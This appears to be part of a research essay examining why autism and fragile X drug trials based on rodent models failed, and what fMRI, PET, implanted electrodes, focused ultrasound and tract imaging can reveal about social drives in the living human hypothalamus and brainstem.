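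Several secondary outcomes improved, including parents' ratings of social responsiveness and quality of life. Sleep problems affected 58% of the arbaclofen group and 35% of the placebo group, so some parents may have guessed which treatment their child was taking. A parallel Canadian trial also missed its main goal, which Parellada told The Transmitter was unsurprising because both studies were too small (*Trials of arbaclofen for autism yield mixed results*). According to *Testing Medicines*, by AIMS-2-TRIALS, the European network began a second trial in November 2025 to study the children who had responded best.

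Bumetanide, a diuretic, also blocks a protein that carries chloride into neurons. High chloride levels can make GABA excite neurons instead of inhibiting them. *Failure of the Nemo Trial* describes how chloride normally falls sharply around birth, but not in rodent models of autism and fragile X. Giving the mothers bumetanide restored normal chloride levels in their offspring and reduced the offspring's abnormal behaviour. Two small placebo-controlled trials in autistic children were positive, but *An Update on Psychopharmacological Treatment of Autism Spectrum Disorder* reports that a later one found no benefit for core symptoms. In September 2021 the sponsors stopped two six-month trials early because bumetanide was doing no better than placebo.

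Balovaptan blocks the V1a receptor for vasopressin. The rodent evidence was less specific for this drug, because it showed that vasopressin matters for social behaviour but not that blocking this receptor would help autistic people. Male meadow voles with extra V1a receptors became more sociable towards a partner, which would suggest activating the receptor instead. In a first trial of 223 men, balovaptan did no better than placebo on ratings of social responsiveness, but did better on scores for everyday social and communication skills. Jacob and colleagues report that two further trials used those scores as the main outcome and found no benefit. One of the two stopped early because it had become very unlikely to succeed.

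The case for oxytocin looked broader. *Oxytocin Improves Autistic Behaviors by Positively Shifting GABA Reversal Potential via NKCC1* notes that mice without oxytocin or its receptor are less social, and that oxytocin restored social behaviour in mice with a mutation in *Cntnap2*, a gene linked to autism. An earlier review, *Targeted pharmacological treatment of autism spectrum disorders*, described its clinical effects as "validated". In 2021 Linmarie Sikich and colleagues reported the largest trial, in which 290 children and adolescents used an oxytocin or placebo nasal spray for 24 weeks. Social withdrawal scores fell by 3.7 points with oxytocin and 3.5 with placebo. In 2022 Adam Guastella and colleagues found no overall benefit in 87 younger children, though those aged 3 to 5 seemed to improve.

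### Why the treatments may have failed

mGluR5 receptors may work differently in rodents and people. *Challenges in developing therapies in fragile X syndrome* (Neul, 2024) cites evidence that patients with fragile X make less protein in the brain than other people, whereas the mouse theory predicts more. Brain scans of men with fragile X also show fewer mGluR5 receptors. If people with fragile X have too little mGluR5 signalling in some brain areas, a drug that blocks the receptor could make learning worse, which would fit the FXLEARN result. Rodents also differ from one another, since increasing mGluR5 activity in the amygdala improved the behaviour of rats with the fragile X mutation.

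The social tests may also have measured the wrong thing, but much of the evidence for mGluR5 blockers came from synapses and learning tasks. Berry-Kravis and colleagues say that improvements in behaviour were less consistent and varied with the strain and laboratory. The failures therefore show that a drug can repair a mouse's synapses without helping patients, but they do not clearly test whether the three-chamber score predicts how well a treatment will work in people.

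Age at treatment explains bumetanide's failure in human trials better than it explains mavoglurant's. Rodents benefited when their mothers took bumetanide around birth or when they received it as pups, but the youngest children in the large trials were two. FXLEARN, which tested mavoglurant, included children as young as three, though researchers could still argue that treatment has to start before birth. *Evaluation of bumetanide as a potential therapeutic agent for Alzheimer's disease* raises another problem with the bumetanide research. The dose in one mouse experiment was probably too low to block the chloride carrier in the brain, so the drug may have worked in some other way.

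Patients with the same diagnosis may have different underlying conditions. Jacob and colleagues note that no single mutation occurs in more than 1% of autistic people. If only a fraction *p* of patients can benefit, the average effect shrinks to *p* times the effect in those patients, and the number of participants needed rises by a factor of about 1/*p*². A trial that would need 100 patients if everyone responded would need 1,600 if only a quarter did. This is a serious problem in autism, but it is a weaker explanation for failed trials in fragile X, where all patients have lost the same protein to varying degrees.

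The rating scales used in human trials also add noise. In one balovaptan trial, adults recruited online improved by 10.9 points on placebo and 4.4 on the drug, while adults the clinics already knew improved by 4.5 on placebo and 4.1 on the drug. Parents or patients who expect a treatment to work can easily report so much improvement on placebo that the drug shows no advantage.

Promising secondary results may often be due to chance. Irritability failed in fragile X and social avoidance looked better, so social avoidance became the next main outcome, and it failed too. The same thing happened with everyday social skills in the trials of arbaclofen and balovaptan for autism. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of a false positive on each of *k* independent measures, the chance of at least one is

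1 − 0.95ᵏ,

or 40% for ten measures. Measures of social behaviour overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is high enough that one good result among many should not carry much weight.

Publication bias could have made the rodent evidence look stronger than it was. In 2013 Konstantinos Tsilidis, John Ioannidis and colleagues examined 4,445 comparisons from animal studies of neurological disorders and found 1,719 significant results, when they expected about 919. Berry-Kravis and colleagues regard the mGluR5 research as generally good, but they identified 15 studies with blinding and suitable control animals, well under a third of the papers, and two that assigned animals to groups at random.

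### Do failed trials refute the biology?

A drug can fail in a trial because of its dose, its side effects or the patients who received it, even if the theory about the brain behind it is right. The eye-tracking results suggest that mavoglurant did affect the brain. Researchers working on bumetanide told The Transmitter, in *French pharma firms terminate trials of bumetanide for autism*, that it was too soon to give up, and criticised the choice of patients. Neul argues against abandoning animal models and points to successful trials in two other genetic disorders, Rett syndrome and CDKL5 deficiency.

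Blaming trial design becomes less convincing each time researchers fix a supposed flaw and the drug still fails. The FXLEARN trial changed the participants' age, the outcome measure, the duration and the dosing at once, and Neul considers the evidence against mGluR5 blockers for fragile X conclusive. No trial has addressed the objections to bumetanide as thoroughly, so its failure is weaker evidence about the underlying biology.

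Rodent research on the hypothalamus has led to useful drugs. In 1998 two teams independently discovered a pair of messengers, now usually called orexins, made by neurons in the rat hypothalamus. Masashi Yanagisawa's laboratory then found that mice without them suddenly fell asleep or collapsed, much like people with narcolepsy. In 2000 researchers examining human brains found that people with narcolepsy had lost most of these neurons. Drug companies developed insomnia drugs that block orexin receptors, and American regulators approved the first, suvorexant, in 2014 after trials with about 2,000 patients.

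This worked because researchers could measure sleep in much the same way in mice and people, and because they knew before the insomnia trials that losing the same neurons affected both alike. The social treatments had neither advantage, and no comparable evidence yet links a human social difficulty to a particular group of hypothalamic neurons.

### Treating a disorder and describing a drive

A drug can fail in patients even when mice and people share the circuit it targets, because it has to correct a fault, often years after the fault arose, by reaching receptors throughout the brain. Describing a social drive only requires knowing how the healthy circuit works. If bumetanide fails in children because chloride levels matter mainly around birth, we learn little from that about how an adult mouse or person recognises a friend. Some of these failures are therefore weak evidence against using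 mice to describe social drives.

A drug that made both rodents and humans more sociable might still work through different neurons in each, as semaglutide seems to do for weight. A test's ability to predict drug effects in humans is neither necessary nor sufficient for an accurate specification. Construct validity matters more, because the specification has to identify the process that produces the behaviour.

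The standard tests fall well short of that criterion. The three-chamber score combines everything that makes a mouse approach or avoid a stranger, including curiosity, smell, fear and perhaps pleasure in company. Social defeat changes several of these at once. The tube test of rank has a similar weakness. To find what triggers a drive, researchers would have to vary what the mouse can see, smell and hear of the stranger, then silence candidate neurons and see which cues still trigger it. To estimate the drive's strength, they could make the mouse give up different amounts of food to reach the stranger.

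A score built this way could still measure something that only mice have. Berry-Kravis and colleagues recommend measuring responses that can be recorded the same way in mice and humans, such as the brain's electrical activity. But scalp electrodes are poorly suited to studying a drive that originates in the hypothalamus, because they mostly pick up activity from the cortex.

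## What can be measured in the living human hypothalamus and brainstem

Scalp electrodes reveal little about the hypothalamus, but researchers have several other ways to study it in living people. The most common is functional MRI (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. In the interview *Understanding the control of instinctive behaviour* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2018), Cornelius Gross, whose laboratory located the mouse neurons for fear of aggressive rivals, said that the hypothalamus is too small to image readily with fMRI. Scanners have improved since then, but the small size of the hypothalamus is only one of the obstacles.

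### Why these regions are hard to see

The hypothalamus and brainstem lie near the middle of the head, far from the coils that pick up the scanner's signal. They also border large blood vessels and fluid-filled spaces that pulse with every heartbeat. *Nuclei-specific hypothalamus networks predict a dimensional marker of stress in humans* describes extra processing steps to remove this interference from the data. *The Role of the Human Hypothalamus in Food Intake Networks* reports that nearby sinuses and bone also distort the image, and that the cell groups, or nuclei, of the hypothalamus are hard to tell apart on a scan.

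To draw the nuclei at all, Neudorfer, Germann and colleagues (2020), in *A high-resolution in vivo magnetic resonance imaging atlas*, averaged scans of 990 young adults. Two of the researchers then outlined 13 nuclei on each side by hand. They measured their agreement with an overlap score,

2 × |*X* ∩ *Y*| / (|*X*| + |*Y*|),

where *X* and *Y* are the two outlines of the same nucleus and 1 means that they match exactly. The average was 0.63. At the point where two outlines differed most, they were 1.44 mm apart on average. The medial preoptic nucleus, part of the area that matters for infant care in mice and marmosets, has a volume of only 8.8 mm³ on each side, about the same as a cube 2 mm wide. An error of 1.44 mm could therefore place much of it in the wrong nucleus.

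Even a perfectly outlined nucleus would contain many kinds of cell. In his review of Gareth Leng's *The Heart of the Brain*, Byrnes explains that he gave up memorising what each nucleus does because neurons with unrelated functions lie side by side. The arcuate nucleus contains at least a dozen populations of neurons, which control growth, appetite, fertility and other processes.

### How many neurons one measurement covers

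An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and gives one value for each. To work out how many neurons a voxel covers, we need the volume of the hypothalamus and the number of neurons in it. Neudorfer and colleagues measured a volume of 833 mm³ for both sides together, and earlier MRI estimates ranged from 600 to 1,100 mm³. *Volumetric Analysis of the Hypothalamus in Huntington Disease Using 3T MRI* cites a similar postmortem figure of 406 mm³ per side, or 812 mm³ in total. Some reviews, including *Deep brain stimulation of the hypothalamic region* (2025), give 4 cm³, nearly five times as much, but none of these measurements supports that figure.

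Counts of human neurons are harder to find. Byrnes found none for the whole hypothalamus, and the closest figure he could cite was about 6 million in rhesus monkeys. The density of neurons in smaller regions allows a rough estimate:

- **Arcuate nucleus:** *Stereologic study of the hypothalamic infundibular nucleus in young and older women* (2000) reports about 520,000 neurons in young women. Neudorfer's volume for this nucleus is 27.3 mm³ per side. That gives about 19,000 neurons per mm³ if the count covers one side, and 9,500 if it covers both.
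- **Amygdala:** García-Amado and Prensa (2012), in *Stereological Analysis of Neuron, Glial and Endothelial Cell Numbers*, counted 15.3 million neurons in 956 mm³, or 16,000 per mm³.

At 16,000 per mm³, the human hypothalamus would have about 13 million neurons. The two arcuate figures would give 8 million and 16 million.

Mouse researchers work with far smaller groups, such as the 800 hypothalamic neurons that made mice eat voraciously. The equivalent human group would probably be larger. *Characterisation of putative retrotrapezoid nucleus (RTN) chemoreceptor neurons* reports that a group of brainstem neurons that help control breathing has about 5,000 cells in humans and about 700 in mice, although some of this difference comes from counting methods. If the hunger neurons increased by the same factor of seven, humans would have about 5,700 of them. The table shows what share of a voxel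 each group would make up if all its cells lay inside it.

| Width of voxel | Volume | Neurons in voxel | Share of 800 neurons | Share of 5,700 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 27 mm³ | 432,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 2 mm | 8 mm³ | 128,000 | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| 1.1 mm | 1.3 mm³ | 21,000 | 4% | 27% |
| 0.8 mm | 0.5 mm³ | 8,200 | 10% | 70% |

In a 2 mm fMRI voxel, a common size in human studies, a small group of cells of one type would contribute little of the signal. In a 0.8 mm voxel it could dominate the signal, but only if the cells were packed together, and many hypothalamic cell types are scattered among others.

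The cortex is denser, at roughly 50,000 neurons per mm³ according to *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*. But neurons with similar responses often cluster there in columns 0.2 to 0.5 mm wide, so a smaller voxel tends to mix fewer kinds of response. In much of the hypothalamus, a smaller voxel may just sample less of the same mixture. Coarse measurements can also miss a change confined to one nucleus. People with Huntington's disease have about as many hypothalamic neurons in total as other people, but 23% fewer in the paraventricular nucleus, according to *Hypothalamic Alterations in Neurodegenerative Diseases and Their Relation to Abnormal Energy Metabolism*.

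### The available methods

| Method | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time | Can it show cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-field fMRI | Blood oxygen | About 1 mm | Seconds | No |
| Receptor imaging | Receptors free to bind a radioactive tracer | About 5 mm | Tens of minutes | No |
| Recording through electrodes | Electrical activity or chemical messengers | Under 1 mm, at the electrode only | Under a second | No |
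| Stimulation through electrodes | Effects of an electric current | A few mm | Seconds to months | Yes, for the stimulated tissue as a whole |
| Focused ultrasound | Effects of sound waves on neurons | A few mm | Minutes to an hour | Yes, for the targeted tissue as a whole |
| Tract imaging | Direction of water movement along nerve fibres | 1–2 mm | None; it shows anatomy | No |

### High-field scanning

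Most hospital scanners have a magnetic field of 1.5 or 3 tesla. A 7-tesla scanner produces a stronger signal, which allows smaller voxels. *Functional Architecture of the Human Hypothalamus* (2025) used 1.1 mm voxels, about a twentieth of the volume of the 3 mm voxels in earlier work, and divided the hypothalamus into subregions according to how their activity rose and fell with that of different parts of the cortex. Robertson, Meylakh and colleagues (2025), in *Regional hypothalamic resting state connectivity with limbic structures*, scanned 150 people in a similar way and found that the lateral, posterior and paraventricular parts were linked with every part of the prefrontal cortex they examined.

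Participants in both studies were resting, so the maps show which regions tend to be active together but not what the hypothalamus does in social situations. *Functional Neuroimaging of Human Hypothalamus in Socioemotional Behavior* reviewed the fMRI literature on that question up to April 2022. Its database searches returned nearly 1,000 results, including duplicates, but fewer than 50 studies of healthy people met the inclusion criteria.

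Newer analyses can get more information from the same kind of data. Medical Xpress' *Study finds hypothalamus helps switch between survival tasks* (2024) reports that patterns of activity in the hypothalamus indicated when people playing a game were switching between survival behaviours, such as hunting and escaping. Players coordinated the new behaviour best when these patterns were synchronised with those in the amygdala. The game involved prey and predators, so it provides little evidence about social drives.

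Some of the clearest evidence about a human social drive comes from the midbrain. In 2020, Livia Tomova, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues kept 40 people alone for ten hours on one day and without food for ten hours on another. The dopamine-producing part of the midbrain responded more strongly to pictures of people socialising after the isolation, and to pictures of food after the fast. Participants who reported stronger cravings also showed stronger responses. A 3-tesla scanner was sufficient because the researchers treated the dopamine area as a whole.

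The result suggests that people miss company somewhat as they miss food, but dopamine neurons probably pass on the need instead of detecting it. The Transmitter describes two opposing types of neuron further upstream, in the mouse hypothalamus, that regulate the wish for company much as a thermostat regulates heat. Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues reported in 2025 that one type is active when a mouse is isolated and the other when it rejoins its companions. If people have both types in the same voxel, activity could rise in one type as it fell in the other, and the scan might show no change.

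### Receptor imaging

Positron emission tomography (PET) can track some of the brain's chemical messengers. Researchers inject a weakly radioactive tracer that binds to one kind of receptor. When the brain releases its own messenger, less of the tracer can bind, and the scanner detects the drop.

In 2013, David Hsu and colleagues used a tracer for opioid receptors, which respond to the body's natural painkillers. They told 18 volunteers that people whose dating profiles they had liked did not like them back. Tracer binding fell in several areas, including the periaqueductal grey, which suggests that the rejection released opioids in those areas. This happened even though the researchers had told the volunteers beforehand that the profiles and rejections were not real.

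That finding bears directly on the wish for approval and concerns a region that Byrnes includes in the Steering Subsystem. But a cube 5 mm wide has a volume of 125 mm³, so some of the signal could come from tissue around the periaqueductal grey. A scan also adds up activity over many minutes, so it cannot show whether the opioids caused the hurt or relieved it. Hsu and colleagues favour relief, because volunteers who rated themselves as more resilient released more opioids in this region. The method also needs a suitable tracer for each receptor, and researchers have struggled to develop one for oxytocin receptors in the living human brain.

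### Electrodes in patients

Surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and, less often, severe headaches, obesity or aggression. Patients are sometimes awake during the operation, so researchers can ask them to do a short task. In a 2024 study, Seth Batten and colleagues used an electrode in the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain, to estimate dopamine and serotonin levels several times a second while four people with Parkinson's disease played the ultimatum game. The patients rejected more offers from humans than from computers, and their dopamine levels were higher when they played with humans. Dopamine also followed the change in value from one offer to the next, while serotonin followed the value of the current offer.

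No scanner can measure two neurotransmitters separately at that speed. But Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons in this region, and four patients are too few to tell how far the pattern applies to healthy people. Doctors also place electrodes where treatment requires them, which is rarely in the hypothalamus.

When surgeons implant an electrode in or near the hypothalamus, switching on a current can show what effects the tissue produces. Neudorfer and colleagues describe a patient with an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus to treat obesity. A current of 2 milliamps made the patient salivate and feel warm, and 6 milliamps caused heat, sweating and dizziness. The symptoms stoped as soon as the current did. In a patient with Alzheimer's disease, the electrode was in the fornix, a bundle of fibres that passes through the hypothalamus. Stimulation there brought back memories, and a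 higher voltage made them more vivid and raised the heart rate from 58 to 74 beats a minute.

A third case is closer to the mouse work on fear. In 2010, William Wilent and colleagues reported that stimulating the ventromedial hypothalamus gave a patient a panic attack. This suggests that the region can produce fear in people too. But the current spreads over several millimetres, so it could not separate fear of predators from fear of rivals, which the mouse experiments could. It also excites fibres that only pass through the region, so the panic may have originated elsewhere.

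### Stimulation for severe aggression

The most direct attempt to change a social drive through the human hypothalamus has been surgery on people with extreme, uncontrollable aggression. According to *Multi-centre analysis of networks and genes modulated by hypothalamic stimulation*, about 30% of psychiatric patients with aggressive behaviour do not respond to drugs or behavioural therapy. Surgeons have operated on some of them, usually in the posterior hypothalamus.

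The practice goes back to Keiji Sano in Japan. The 2025 review of hypothalamic stimulation reports that he treated 51 patients in 1970 and reduced aggression in 95% of them, and it calls this the first use of deep brain stimulation in the hypothalamus. But Sano's title refers to "stimulation and destruction". He used a current to find the right place and then destroyed the tissue, so his results show the effect of losing part of the hypothalamus. Modern surgeons leave the electrode in place and can adjust the current or turn it off.

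*Deep brain stimulation may be a viable option* followed 12 patients with neurodevelopmental disorders for 18 months after surgery. Their scores on an aggression scale had fallen substantially at 6 months and were lower still at 12 and 18 months. The multi-centre analysis of about 30 patients found that 91% improved and that children improved most. Patients did better when the stimulated spot had stronger links with the periaqueductal grey and certain other regions, as estimated from scans of healthy people.

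These results are encouraging for patients who have run out of other treatments, but they are weak evidence about how aggression works. The 12 patients had no comparison group with the current switched off, and carers who have agreed to brain surgery may report an improvement because they expect one. Stimulation may also reduce aggression by making patients calmer or less alert in general. The target is also different from the human counterpart of the mouse's best-known attack area, which is in the ventromedial hypothalamus. Researchers could learn more by switching the current off for short periods without telling the carers, and by measuring affection and fear alongside aggression. However, switching the current off would be hard to justify for a patient who might injure someone during the test.

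### Focused ultrasound

Ultrasound can reach deep brain regions without surgery, so healthy volunteers can take part in studies. A device sends sound waves through the skull so that they meet at one point, where they briefly alter the activity of neurons. Researchers can compare real stimulation with a sham version, as Tina Chou and colleagues did with 30 people in 2024. Real ultrasound aimed at the amygdala reduced its response when the volunteers expected something unpleasant.

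Targeting the hypothalamus with ultrasound requires a smaller focus. In 2025, Eleanor Martin and colleagues described a helmet with 256 sound sources that could focus ultrasound on a few cubic millimetres. They aimed it at a visual relay deep in the brain, and one type of stimulation reduced activity in the visual cortex for at least 40 minutes. At 16,000 neurons per mm³, a 3 mm³ focus in the hypothalamus would still cover about 48,000 neurons.

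Nobody appears to have changed a social reaction by applying ultrasound to the human hypothalamus or brainstem. Tomova's isolation experiment would be a good place to start. If ultrasound applied to the preoptic area changed how much people craved company after ten hours alone, but not how much they craved food after a fast, the region would have a causal role in the craving for company. Researchers would also need to rule out that the ultrasound had just made people drowsy or uncomfortable.

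### Tract imaging

Diffusion MRI maps bundles of nerve fibres by measuring the direction in which water moves, because water moves more easily along fibres than across them. In the multi-centre study of aggression, researchers used such maps to work out which pathways passed through the stimulated tissue. The maps are indirect because each voxel combines the signal from many fibres. *Unraveling the secrets of white matter* reports that a cube of rodent white matter 0.1 mm wide contained between 1,000 and more than 13,000 fibres. A 2 mm voxel has 8,000 times that volume, although human fibres differ from rodent fibres in size and spacing. The method also cannot show which way signals travel.

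Researchers can check these maps against donated brains, which they can scan for many hours and then slice and stain. In 2024, Brian Edlow and colleagues did this with three brains, using stains to locate cell groups in the brainstem and hypothalamus before tracing the pathways between them. They were studying wakefulness, but the same approach would suit the proposed pathways for social drives.

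Even a correct map of the fibres would miss some of the hypothalamus's signals. Leng points out that neuropeptides such as oxytocin can leave any part of a neuron, spread through the surrounding tissue and last for minutes. Where they act depends on which cells have the right receptors, so a receptor map is more informative than a wiring diagram for these signals.

### Filling in the specification

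The table sets out what human methods can contribute to each entry in a specification and what only animal work can reach at present.

| Entry | From living people | From animals only |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which situations change activity in a region, as isolation did in the midbrain | Which cells respond, and to which sight, sound or smell |
| Computation | Whether a region's response depends on a combination of factors | How particular cells combine their inputs |
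| Output | Feelings, heart rate and hormones; release of some messengers | Which cell group produces each effect |
| Strengths | How people trade one drive against another | The strength of connections between identified cells |
| Coupling to learning | How dopamine changes during a social task | Which hypothalamic cells influence the dopamine neurons, and how experience changes them |

People can also report what they feel, which matters most for drives such as shame and the wish for approval. The patient with the electrode in the lateral hypothalamus could describe warmth and dizziness, whereas researchers have to guess a mouse's feelings from its behaviour.

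Animal methods are also limited. Gross told Cashin-Garbutt that the tools for switching mouse neurons on and off are crude because they activate or suppress whole groups of cells, which breaks the circuit instead of adjusting it. Researchers can more easily use these tools to identify which cells a drive needs than to measure how much each connection contributes.

Researchers can scan macaques at high field and also record from their single neurons, so macaques could connect the two kinds of evidence. If a macaque's preoptic area responded to isolation in a scanner, electrodes could show which neurons produced the signal. That would help researchers interpret the same signal in a person, provided the person's preoptic area had the same mixture of neuron types.
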